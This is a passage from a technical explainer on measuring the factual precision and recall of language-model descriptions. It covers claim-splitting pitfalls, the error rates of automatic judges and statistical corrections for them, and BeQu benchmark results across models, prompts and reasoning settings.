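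A program that splits text into claims can produce the same effect even when the model adds no padding. From one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, the other three are too, so the sentence counts as four true claims.

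Padding can raise a text's F1@K score, because each extra supported claim increases the score until the text reaches the target. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer outputs. The formula published for VeriFastScore is more lenient because it also counts unsupported claims towards the target.

A better remedy is to delete any claim that follows from another in the same text, and to exclude general statements not about the subject. LLMpedia's limit of ten distinct claims per article also reduces the effect, as long as the ten are not trivial. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts per text and the share of refusals alongside the score. In their comparison, two small models had similar scores of about 40%, but one wrote 17 facts per biography and the other 46. An evaluator can also list the essential facts in advance, such as birthplace, profession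 and main works, and report their accuracy separately.

#### Two people in one description

Suppose a model writes that Michael Jordan won six NBA championships and became a professor of computer science at Berkeley. The first claim is true of the basketball player, and the second is true of a computer scientist with the same name. If a search for the name returns pages about both men, the judge can find support for each claim and give the description a score of 100%, even though it combines two people.

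The result depends on the evidence. If the evaluator had only the basketball player's Wikipedia article, the professorship would be unverifiable, so the supported share would fall but the precision would remain 100%. The evaluator could not tell from either score what had gone wrong.

LLMpedia can also make this error at an earlier stage. It keeps one article per name, so if one article links to "Dresden" meaning the German city and another links to "Dresden" meaning a town in the United States, the program treats the two as the same place. Saeed and Razniewski say that separating them would require linking that takes context into account.

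The evaluator can reduce confusion between entities with the same name by deciding which entity the description is about before splitting it into claims, recording that entity's identifier, and accepting only evidence about that entity. Each claim can also include a short identification, as in "the computer scientist Michael Jordan won six NBA championships", which the evidence would not support. It is safer to take the identification from the reference than from the generated text, which may be wrong. If the text gave the wrong birthplace for Vannevar Bush, for example, adding "the engineer Vannevar Bush, born in Chelsea" to every claim would make all of them fail.

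#### True claims in a misleading order

Checking claims one at a time can miss a false impression created by their order. For example, a description might say, "Vannevar Bush published an essay about an imagined desk for storing documents. The US government put him in charge of wartime research." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the essay came first and perhaps led to the appointment. In fact, he already held the post when the essay appeared in 1945. A program that checks each sentence separately misses this error and gives the text a score of 100%.

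Splitting a sentence into separate claims also loses causal links. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Separate evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that the victory strengthened the reputation. VeriScore is designed to keep such a sentence whole, but the judge often finds it inconclusive because a search extract seldom covers the entire connection.

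One fix is to extract the connections as separate claims. The evaluator would add "Bush published the essay before he took charge of wartime research", and a judge with the right dates could refute it. Another fix is to have a judge or a human reader compare whole paragraphs with the reference and consider what a reader would conclude from each paragraph. Neither fix captures a slant that comes from emphasis alone. LLMpedia's persona articles had nearly the same precision but gave quite different impressions of colonial rule, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that a high-precision article can still be organized in a misleading way.

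#### Coarse and fine splitting

A text's score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits it. The description of Bush has five sentences. If each sentence counts as one claim, the evidence fully supports only the second and third. The original ten claims can also be split further. "American engineer" can become two claims, and so can the statement about Bush's wartime post. The publication of "As We May Think" in 1945 can become three: that it is an essay, that Bush wrote it, and that it appeared in 1945.

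| Split | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Supported share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| As in the example | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 88% |
| Finer | 14 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 79% | 92% |

Every row uses the same text and evidence. Splitting the text into smaller claims raises the score here because the true statements contain more details to separate. It could lower the score if the errors were in the most detailed sentences.

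Splitting a text into claims can also create claims that aren't in it. Rajendhran and colleagues give the example of a response that listed the challenges of navigating a rainforest, including unpredictable weather that can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, then marked it as unsupported. VeriFastScore handled this example correctly but made similar mistakes elsewhere, sometimes joining unrelated parts of a sentence into a causal claim.

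No split is correct for every purpose, but an evaluator can use the same splitting program and instructions for every model in a comparison. The evaluator can also publish the resulting claims and the number of claims per 100 words. Running a second splitter on part of the sample shows how much the scores depend on the choice of splitter. Rajendhran and colleagues also point to DecompScore, a measure designed to test how consistently a program splits text.

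People should compare a sample of the extracted claims with the original text before checking them against evidence. When one of the VeriFastScore researchers reviewed 401 claims from 21 responses, every claim had a basis in the text, but the program had missed at least one claim in 29% of the responses. A missed claim gets no verdict, so it doesn't lower the score if it is false.

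## Measuring the errors of the automatic judge

The supported share of a text is the share of its claims that the judge marked as supported. To find out how far this is from the true share, an evaluator has people label a sample of the claims and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The evaluator can also give the judge statements whose correct verdict is already known.

### Comparing the judge with people

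A confusion matrix counts every combination of human label and judge verdict. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) published enough figures to reconstruct one for CREATE, a benchmark that asks models for chains of facts linking two entities, such as an actor and a film. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, decides whether each relation in a chain is true. One of the researchers checked 346 relations by searching the web, and the published rates imply these counts:

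| Researcher's label | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 211 | 63 | 274 |
| False | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| Total | 215 | 131 | 346 |

The rows show that the judge accepted 77% of the true relations and rejected 94% of the false ones. The columns show that 98% of the accepted relations were true, but only 52% of the rejected ones were false. Deleting everything the judge rejected would therefore remove almost as many true relations as false ones.

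No single score captures all of this. The judge agreed with the researcher on 81% of the relations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the 77% and the 94%, was 0.86. Kappa, a third measure, allows for agreement by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The researcher labelled 21% of the relations false, and the judge rejected 38%. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 57% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.806 − 0.571) ÷ (1 − 0.571), or 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

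With three verdicts, the matrix has nine cells, all worth publishing. A judge that marks a refuted claim as unverifiable leaves the supported share unchanged but raises the precision on decided claims. If it marks the same claim as supported, both scores rise.

The human labels contain errors too, so ideally two people label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict, then discuss and settle their disagreements. Their agreement before the discussion, measured by kappa, shows how clear-cut the task is.

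Changing the judge can alter a model's score without altering its rank. Wadhwa and colleagues rescored six model configurations with two other judges, and the order stayed the same. But GPT-5-mini's score at its lowest reasoning setting ranged from 6.8 to 9.9, depending on the judge. These scores also include the judge's rating of how specific each connection is. A judge that is accurate enough to rank models may therefore be too inaccurate to measure what share of a model's statements are true.

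### Positive and negative controls

Controls need far less human labour than a labelled sample. A positive control is a set of statements that the judge should accept, and a negative control is a set that it should not accept.

Giordano and Razniewski ran both on Google's Gemma 4 26B, the judge for BeQu. They had chosen it from seven candidates because it was cheap to run, agreed well with people, and had an average kappa of 0.721 with the other six models. Agreement with other models is the weakest of these reasons, since language models can share mistakes.

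The positive control consisted of 7,479 triples that a language model had extracted from the Wikipedia articles in the reference, submitted as if a model under test had written them. The judge accepted 91.5% of them. The negative control consisted of 3,065 Wikipedia triples whose objects were replaced with the object of the same relation for another entity, so that a person might get someone else's birth date. The judge accepted 2.2% of these. Each triple went through the usual search for relevant passages, so these figures measure the search and the judge together.

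The judge accepted only 56.2% of the triples extracted from web pages. Giordano and Razniewski attribute this mostly to passages that the search missed and to triples that were garbled or off topic. Some of these rejections were therefore correct, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often the judge rejects true facts. It shows, however, that the 91.5% applies to facts stated in a Wikipedia article, which are the easiest to find.

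The negative control is also fairly easy, because another person's birth date is usually wrong by years, whereas a model's own errors can be close to the truth. Harder controls would change a year by one, replace a town with a neighbouring one, or reverse the subject and object. It would also help to know how the judge classified the swapped triples it did not accept. If it called most of them neutral instead of contradictory, it would keep false claims out of the supported share but understate the refuted share.

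A small human check gave lower figures than the controls. People chose the same label as the judge, out of three, for 80% of 200 triples. Agreement was 84% when the judge compared a model's triple with reference passages, and 75% when it looked for a reference fact among the model's triples. With 100 triples in each group, these two figures have margins of error of seven to eight percentage points. On the second task, the judge was sometimes too literal. For example, one model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but the judge did not count this as covering the reference fact that it is a branch line.

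### Rare errors and balanced samples

When very few claims are false, even a good judge can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false. The judge flags 8 of them, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 true claims, or about 20. Only 8 of the about 28 flags are correct. The next table compares this with a test of the same judge on a sample in which half the claims are false.

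| | 10 of 1,000 claims false | 500 of 1,000 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 8 | 400 |
| True claims flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Flags that are right | 29% | 98% |
| Verdicts that are right | 97.8% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.78 |

An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would expect nearly every flag to be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't show that flags are less reliable in the left-hand column, because it is higher there. A judge that never flagged anything would have even higher accuracy, at 99%, but a kappa of 0.

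For LLMpedia's human check, Saeed and Razniewski sampled 33 claims that the judge had marked as supported, 33 as refuted and 33 as unverifiable. An annotator saw each claim with the judge's evidence and verdict, said whether the verdict was right, and chose another if it was not.

| Judge's verdict | Claims checked | Verdicts upheld | Share of claims in the audit's random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
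| Supported | 33 | 87.9% | 68.4% |
| Refuted | 33 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| Unverifiable | 33 | 93.9% | 30.5% |

The annotator judged 37 of the 99 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the 68.4% figure is sound because the disagreements largely cancel out, with the supported total rising only from 33 to 37.

The errors cancel only because the sample is balanced. A third of its verdicts are "refuted", so the claims that the annotator changed from "refuted" to "supported" could offset those changed the other way. In the encyclopedia, 1.2% of verdicts are "refuted", so changes to them can offset very little.

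With each verdict weighted by its real frequency, the human check suggests a supported share of 60% to 62%, below the published 68.4%. If 87.9% of the supported verdicts are right, they contribute 0.684 × 0.879, or 60.1% of all claims. Even if every overturned verdict in the other two classes should have been "supported", that would add only 2.1 points. The 60% to 62% estimate is rough because only 33 supported verdicts were checked. The share of those verdicts that are right could be anywhere from about 73% to 95%, which puts the supported share between about 50% and 67%.

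The sample is even less informative about the refuted share. If just one of the 33 claims marked as supported was really refuted, it would scale up to 2.1% of the encyclopedia's claims, more than the whole published refuted share. Even if the annotator had found no refuted claims among the 33, the true rate among supported verdicts could still be as high as 9%.

Some of the published figures also conflict. If the annotator upheld 81.8% of the 33 refuted verdicts, the annotator must have marked at least 27 claims as refuted, but the reported total is 24. A second check, on claims that the judge had compared with web pages, used ten claims per verdict. The reported agreement for supported claims is 93.3%, but with ten claims it has to be a multiple of 10%. The annotator could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement.

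In a better design, a person would review every refuted verdict, since these are rare. LLMpedia's random sample, with 567 articles and up to ten claims each, has at most about 70. The remaining effort should go to the common verdicts, where even a small error rate means many misjudged claims. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen supported verdicts and finds none that should have been refuted, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1%.

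### Correcting the observed share

A judge's error rates can be used to correct its totals. Let θ be the true share of supported claims, h the judge's hit rate (the share of supported claims that it accepts) and f its false-acceptance rate (the share of other claims that it accepts). The share it accepts, p, is made up of correct and incorrect acceptances:

p = h × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

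θ = (p − f) ÷ (h − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In CREATE, h is 0.770 and f is 4/72, or 0.056. If the same judge accepted 600 of 1,000 new relations of a similar kind, the corrected share would be (0.600 − 0.056) ÷ (0.770 − 0.056), or 76%, which is 16 percentage points higher than the raw figure.

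The raw share can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. A model that is right half the time appears to score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to score 84%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

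The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in h and f as well as in p. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the margin for the 1,000 new relations is about seven points. It would be about four if we counted only the uncertainty in p.

Claims from the same article also tend to be right or wrong together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in using GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are alike. In a test on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected the study's totals for 65,704 pairs. To find the margin of error, they redrew whole papers at random 10,000 times, varying the two error rates each time. An evaluator of encyclopedia articles can redraw whole articles in the same way.

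#### When the correction is unstable

The formula divides by h − f, so it magnifies every error when the judge accepts true and false claims at similar rates. If h is 0.55 and f is 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the observed share changes the result by ten percentage points.

The correction is also unstable when false claims are rarer than the judge's false alarms. In the worked case with 10 false claims, the judge flagged 2.8% of all claims, with a hit rate of 80% for false claims and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The corrected share of false claims is (0.028 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or 1.0%, which is right. But if the evaluator had estimated the false-alarm rate from 200 true claims, 4 of which the judge flagged, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. At 0.8%, the corrected share would be 2.5%, and at anything above 2.8% it would be negative.

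Error rates measured on one kind of text may be wrong for another. In BeQu's controls, the judge accepted 91.5% of true triples (h = 0.915) and 2.2% of false ones (f = 0.022). It accepted 92.8% of the triples from GPT-5 Nano, the most cautious model in BeQu, so the formula estimates that 101% of that model's triples are true. The judge evidently accepts GPT-5 Nano's true statements more often than it accepts triples extracted from Wikipedia, perhaps because a cautious model states mostly well-known facts.

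Borrowed error rates can even put two models in the wrong order. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers to biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (h − f = 0.09) than Qwen's (h − f = 0.38). Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the confidence interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

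Exam answers differ from claims about entities, and a judge with good evidence should do better than this. But the result applies directly to comparisons like LLMpedia's. The annotator checked only claims from GPT-5-mini's articles, so the judge's error rates on Llama's and DeepSeek's articles are unknown.

#### When human labels alone are better

People who can label claims to test a judge could instead label a random sample of the model's claims and report the share that are true. Lee and colleagues worked out when each option gives the smaller margin of error, assuming an unlimited supply of automatic verdicts. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims, the estimate corrected for its errors has the smaller margin only when between 17% and 83% of the model's claims are true. If the judge is right less than about 85% of the time, human labels alone always give the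 smaller margin.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the standard. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. When nearly all of a model's claims are supported, a few hundred human labels may well be more informative than a corrected total from thousands of automatic verdicts.

### Combining human labels with automatic verdicts

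Newer methods use the human labels both as a direct estimate and as a check on the judge. The simplest is prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's acceptance rate on all the claims by its average error on the human-labeled sample. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 5,000 claims. In a random sample of 200 of them, people find 74% supported and the judge accepts 68%. The judge is 6 points too low on the sample, so the estimated share of supported claims is 70 + 6, or 76%.

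A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

Estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share of all claims − judge's share in the sample)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 76% again. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate is the human figure of 74%. The method chooses the λ that minimises the expected error, and λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse. A useless judge therefore has little effect on the estimate, whereas it drives the Rogan–Gladen result to extreme values. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimated lead of 14 to 15 points was three times the real gap, so Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when the judge is this poor.

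Other methods use the sample to estimate how often each verdict is right, then apply those rates to all the verdicts. The reweighting of LLMpedia's supported share above works this way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that, like PPI++, makes better use of the labels than the Rogan–Gladen correction does. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead fits the true share to the human and automatic labels together, while limiting how high the judge's error rates can be.

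Which method is valid depends on how the labelled claims were chosen. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the model's own output. If an evaluator deliberately includes equal numbers of true and false claims, the result will be biased, as Lee and colleagues show in simulations. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such a sample, since h and f don't depend on the mix of true and false claims, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same everywhere. For comparing models, a random sample from each model's output is safer, though it requires more labels.

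### Memory, model families and conflicting evidence

A judge may answer from memory instead of from the evidence. In CREATE, the judge has only its memory to use, because the prompt contains no documents. Wadhwa and colleagues instructed it to accept plausible relations and not to reject facts for being obscure, yet it rejected 23% of the true ones. They found that errors were most common with little-known entities and with relations that the judge misread. In one case, it reported no verifiable record of a musician named Rick McPhail, who has played guitar in the German band Tocotronic. Such a judge penalises a model for giving correct facts that are missing from the judge's own memory, and the penalty is largest for little-known entities.

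Supplying evidence should reduce such errors, but a judge can still ignore it. An evaluator can test for this by altering the evidence. If the evaluator changes Vannevar Bush's birthplace in the passage from Everett to Chelsea, a judge that follows the evidence will mark "born in Everett" as refuted. If the evaluator removes the birthplace, the verdict should be "unverifiable". Requiring the judge to quote the sentence behind each verdict lets a program easily check that the sentence is in the passage.

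A judge may also favour models from its own family. None of the three validations tested for this, and some of their designs could not have revealed it. LLMpedia's judge is an OpenAI model, and so is the model that ranked first. CREATE's standard judge and the two alternatives that also ranked models all came from OpenAI, so they could agree on the ranking even if they all favoured OpenAI models.

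The available evidence doesn't suggest that judges strongly favour models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma 4 judge underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen, but Mistral Large did the same to a similar degree, so the cause was more likely something in the answers than family bias. BeQu's Gemma judge placed the three Gemma 3 models 15th, 17th and 20th out of 20, though they might have ranked lower still under another judge. The best test is to have people label claims from each model, then compare the judge's h and f for models from its own family with those for other models. Adding a second judge from another company is a cheaper safeguard.

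LLMpedia's judge can receive text from up to three web pages at once, but its instructions don't cover cases where one page confirms a claim and another contradicts it. Such a claim fits the definitions of both "supported" and "refuted", so the correct verdict is unclear. BeQu's rule of answering "neutral" in such cases is sensible, but the published controls don't test whether the judge follows it.

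An evaluator can test how the judge handles conflicting evidence by taking claims it labeled correctly, adding a passage that contradicts the evidence, and counting how often the verdict changes to "neutral". Running each case with the passages in both orders would show whether the judge favors whichever comes first. A separate "conflicting" label would be better still, because a person could then review claims on which good sources disagree, such as the date of Bush's death, without having to sort them from claims that no source mentions.

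## Measuring what a description leaves out

A model can get a high supported share by stopping early. A description that says only "Vannevar Bush was an American engineer" has a supported share of 100%. To measure what is missing, an evaluator lists the facts in the reference and calculates the share of them that the description states, which is called recall.

Suppose the encyclopedia article on Bush yields a list of 20 facts. The ten-claim description covers six of them: his nationality and profession, his studies at Tufts, the differential analyzer, his wartime post, the 1945 essay on the memex, and the National Medal of Science. Seven claims are supported, but they match six facts because the list combines the essay's date and subject in one entry. The description gives the wrong birthplace and omits the other 13 facts, including Bush's presidency of the Carnegie Institution and his 1945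 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Recall is therefore 6/20, or 30%. With a supported share of 70%, F1 is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3), or 0.42.

| Description of Bush | Supported share | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, supported | 100% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Ten claims, 7 supported, covering 6 facts | 70% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Thirty claims, 18 supported, covering 15 facts | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |

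Researchers were scoring definitions against lists of expected facts long before language models could write them. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees reported that people agreed well enough on the basic concepts in a definition to make recall measurable. Precision was harder to measure, so Voorhees used the length of the answer as a crude substitute. Programs can now split a text into claims, which makes measuring precision routine, and it is harder to decide which facts belong on the list.

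SAFE and VeriScore avoid the list by dividing the number of supported claims by a target, K. With K = 20, the Bush description would score 7/20, and any seven true statements about him would get the same score. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) object in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that K is hard to choose and that the score doesn't identify the missing facts.

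Even with a list of reference facts, matching is difficult because several statements can together imply a fact that none of them expresses alone. *LongRecall* (2025) therefore counts a reference fact as covered if any combination of the generated statements implies it. Ten statements have 1,023 combinations, so a program can't check every combination for a long text.

### BeQu: checking in both directions

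Giordano and Razniewski's BeQu benchmark measures precision and recall for open requests. For each entity, it uses the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages as evidence, from which a language model extracted reference triples. The model under test receives the entity's name and instructions to return all the facts it knows as triples, or an empty list if it doesn't know the entity.

The judge then measures precision, here the share of the model's triples that the evidence supports, by comparing each triple with the ten most relevant passages from the evidence. It measures recall by checking whether the model's whole answer implies a reference triple.

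An early trial on the Donald L. Conner House, a listed historic building, shows the two kinds of failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, the address and the year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five triples but included none of these facts. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and the wrong town. Opus's omissions mainly lowered its recall, while GPT-5.4's errors lowered both its recall and its precision.

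In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models on 500 of the benchmark's 10,000 entities, five times each. In every run they checked 1,000 of the model's triples and 1,000 reference triples. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Triples per entity | Precision | Contradicted | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 8.8% | 34.9% | 0.45 |
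| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 6.7% | 26.4% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 14.4% | 24.6% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 3.1% | 8.9% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 18.1% | 5.6% | 0.09 |

Gemini 3 Flash ranked first, with an F1 of 0.452, and no model's recall exceeded 35%. GPT-5 Nano had the cleanest output but ranked 18th. Across all 20 models, the judge found support for 64% of the generated triples and found 19% of the reference triples in the answers.

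Although Gemini 3 Flash has a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4, a publisher might well prefer GPT-5.4. Gemini covers 8.5 percentage points more of the reference, but roughly 16 of its 45 triples per entity lack support, compared with about 3 of GPT-5.4's 20.

Models that wrote more didn't reliably get a higher F1. Qwen 3.5 27B wrote the most, 60 triples per entity, and ranked 12th, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 13 and ranked third. The correlation between length and F1 was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance with 20 models.

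Most of the missing facts were left out rather than contradicted. GPT-5.4's answers neither confirmed nor contradicted 69.9% of the reference triples, and contradicted only 3.7%. In one contradiction, a model gave Mikhail Pashnin's birth year as 1986, while the reference gives 1989. Errors like this lower both scores, because the false date is also one of the model's own statements.

The 20 models include none of the newest releases, and the benchmark's website listed no newer ones in May 2026. The most recent model with a published BeQu result is GPT-5.5. In a June test of nine OpenAI models on 200 entities, it had an F1 of 0.443, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.135. That test used a different sample, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

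### How the request changes the answer

#### Reasoning effort

Many models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. Giordano and Razniewski varied this setting for three of them:

| Model | Effort | Triples per entity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Low | 11 | 85.3% | 17.2% | 0.29 |
| | Medium | 19 | 79.7% | 24.7% | 0.38 |
| | High | 23 | 76.9% | 30.6% | 0.44 |
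| GPT-5.4 | Low | 21 | 83.5% | 24.4% | 0.38 |
| | Medium | 21 | 84.2% | 26.5% | 0.40 |
| | High | 23 | 85.1% | 26.0% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 11 | 92.2% | 23.5% | 0.37 |
| | Medium | 13 | 87.9% | 26.2% | 0.40 |
| | High | 15 | 88.6% | 24.5% | 0.38 |

Only Opus changed much. Its recall rose by 13 points, but it also wrote twice as many triples, so the extra effort may simply have made it write more. Recall for the other two changed by less than three points, which is not far above the variation between repeated runs.

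In the spring of 2026, Giordano and Razniewski ran the same experiment on 200 entities with a different judge. Opus scored between 0.47 and 0.48 at every reasoning level, and they concluded that reasoning had negligible benefit. The autumn results do not support that conclusion for Opus. Its score at a given setting evidently depends on details of the evaluation or changes in how the provider serves the model.

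Reasoning has a clearer benefit in tests with direct questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning let models answer simple factual questions they could hardly ever answer without it, even though the questions needed no deduction. But a false statement during the reasoning raises the chance of a false answer.

The two results are compatible because a direct question gives the model one fact to search for, while a request for everything doesn't specify which facts to search for. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best recalls stored facts. A higher effort setting may therefore produce more unhelpful reasoning. REAP's separate queries for each border or period suggest that specifying what to search for matters more than the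 amount of reasoning.

#### Prompts and fixed schemas

BeQu's standard prompt, taken from GPTKB, lets the model invent its own relation names. The researchers compared it with the prompt of LMCRAWL, an extraction system from 2023, and with prompts that prescribe a schema (a standard vocabulary of relations). One schema was Wikidata's, and the other was from Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing things on web pages. Each schema had a loose prompt and a strict prompt, and the strict prompt allowed only relations from a supplied list.

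The strict versions made the models more precise and much less complete. With the Wikidata list, GPT-5.4 wrote 7 triples per entity instead of 25. Its precision rose from 71% to 83%, and its recall fell from about 25% to 13%. Part of the drop in recall is inevitable, because the reference triples come from free text and many express facts for which the list has no relation. A strict schema suits someone filling known fields in a database, and its low recall shouldn't count against the model.

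The best prompt also depends on the model. GPTKB's prompt gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 their highest F1 but gave Llama 4 Scout its lowest, 0.114. Llama reached 0.198 with LMCRAWL's prompt. That prompt also made DeepSeek write 9,247 triples about one entity, so an evaluator should look at the longest answers before calculating an average length.

Repeating the instructions in a prompt can improve recall. In the spring tests, Kimi K2.5's recall rose from 27.2% to 31.6% when the prompt included the instructions three times, but including them five or ten times made the results much worse.

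#### The number of facts requested

Giordano and Razniewski tried seven ranges for the number of facts that the prompt suggests, from a tenth of the standard numbers to double. With the lowest range, GPT-5.4 wrote 11 triples per entity and had a recall of 20.7%. Its recall peaked at 27.9% with 24 triples per entity and then stayed level, even though the model wrote 33 with one of the higher ranges.

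DeepSeek's longer answers did not match more of the reference. As they grew from 38 to 56 triples per entity, recall slipped from 28.0% to 27.2% and precision fell from 55% to 49%. Llama never wrote more than about eight triples, whatever the prompt suggested.

Scores can be compared only within the same experiment. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4's precision was 84% in the main ranking but 71% in the tests of prompts and ranges. Repeated runs in the ranking varied by less than one point, so a setting other than the prompt must have differed.

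### Empty answers about real people

A separate test covered 100 entities from each of ten domains. All three models tested did best on events and worst on persons. GPT-5.4's recall was 39.6% on events and 13.5% on persons.

GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of the 100 persons, and each empty answer counts as zero recall. Its average recall on the other 68 was about 20%, the same as on artifacts and close to its 20.7% on locations. The low score for persons is therefore due more to empty answers than to incomplete descriptions. Its 81.6% precision on persons covers only the people it wrote about, because an empty answer contains nothing to check.

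DeepSeek's results suggest that GPT-5.4 lost little by declining to answer. DeepSeek's recall on persons was 12.6%, slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, and only 35.3% of its statements had support. An empty answer is also easier for a publisher to deal with than a false one, since an editor can see the gap and look the person up.

GPT-5.4 also covered more of the reference for popular entities. In the test by popularity, its recall was 24% for the least documented group, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the best documented, while its precision stayed between 74% and 79%. An open request to this model about an obscure entity therefore mostly yields fewer facts, whereas a test of single facts would record more wrong answers. DeepSeek's precision, however, fell from 63% for the best documented group to 51% for the other two.

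### Invented entities

Declining to answer is useful only if the model declines in the right cases. BeQu's 100 invented entities test this:

| Model | Invented entities it wrote about |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 |

In the spring, the list had only ten names, and GPT-5.4 wrote nothing about any of them. Ten names are far too few to show that a model never makes things up. A model that described 22% of invented entities would still pass the test about one time in twelve.

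Llama's result shows that short answers don't indicate caution. It wrote only about six triples per entity, yet it described nearly everything on the invented list. Its answers for the 1,000 real entities in the domain test cover only 721 different subjects, so it seems to have left more real entities undescribed than invented ones. This may be because a model can guess a type, a country and a purpose from a name like "International Airport of Andorra", but almost nothing from an obscure person's name.

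GPT-5.4 distinguishes the two groups much better, but it still makes two kinds of error, giving 32 empty answers for real people and writing 22 descriptions of things that don't exist. Reporting only the first figure would favour a model that always writes a description, and reporting only the second would favour one that never does.

### What the recall figure is a share of

A recall of 26% means that a description covers about a quarter of the facts on a list, not a quarter of everything there is to know about the entity. A program compiled the list from a limited set of pages, and the list has several faults.

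The reference set contains duplicates. The 500 entities in the main test have 45,312 reference triples, or about 91 each. GPT-5.4 wrote roughly 17 supported triples per entity, but its recall of 26.4% corresponds to about 24 reference triples. GPT-5 Nano wrote 4 supported triples per entity and covered about 8 reference triples. Averaging over entities of different sizes may account for some of the difference, but the more likely cause is that several pages state the same fact and each statement has its own triple. Facts repeated on many websites therefore count several times, which favours models that mention the best-known facts.

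The reference triples also contain noise. More than four fifths of them came from web pages, and some are garbled or about something else, so no good description would include them. The judge's errors also put perfect recall out of reach. When Giordano and Razniewski submitted the reference triples themselves as a model's answer, the judge recognised only 92.9% of them.

Finally, the list grows with the number of pages. Since 20 pages hold only 41% of the information in 200, GPT-5.4's recall against 200 pages could be as low as about 11%, even with the same answers. Giordano and Razniewski argue that the ranking should hold because every model is scored against the same list. That is reasonable for large gaps between models, but the percentages depend on the list as much as on the models.

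To handle duplicates and irrelevant facts, Dejl and colleagues' program drops statements that have little to do with the request, then determines which of the remaining ones imply others. It counts statements that imply each other as one fact. It can also produce the shortest set of additions that would make the answer complete, which is more useful to an editor than a percentage.

The program requires a lot of computation because it compares statements in pairs. For 20 statements in an answer and 91 in the reference, the formula from Dejl and colleagues gives 11,830 comparisons for one entity. They found that simply giving a language model all the texts and asking what was missing worked surprisingly well, though the results were less robust and less detailed.

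### Weighting facts by importance

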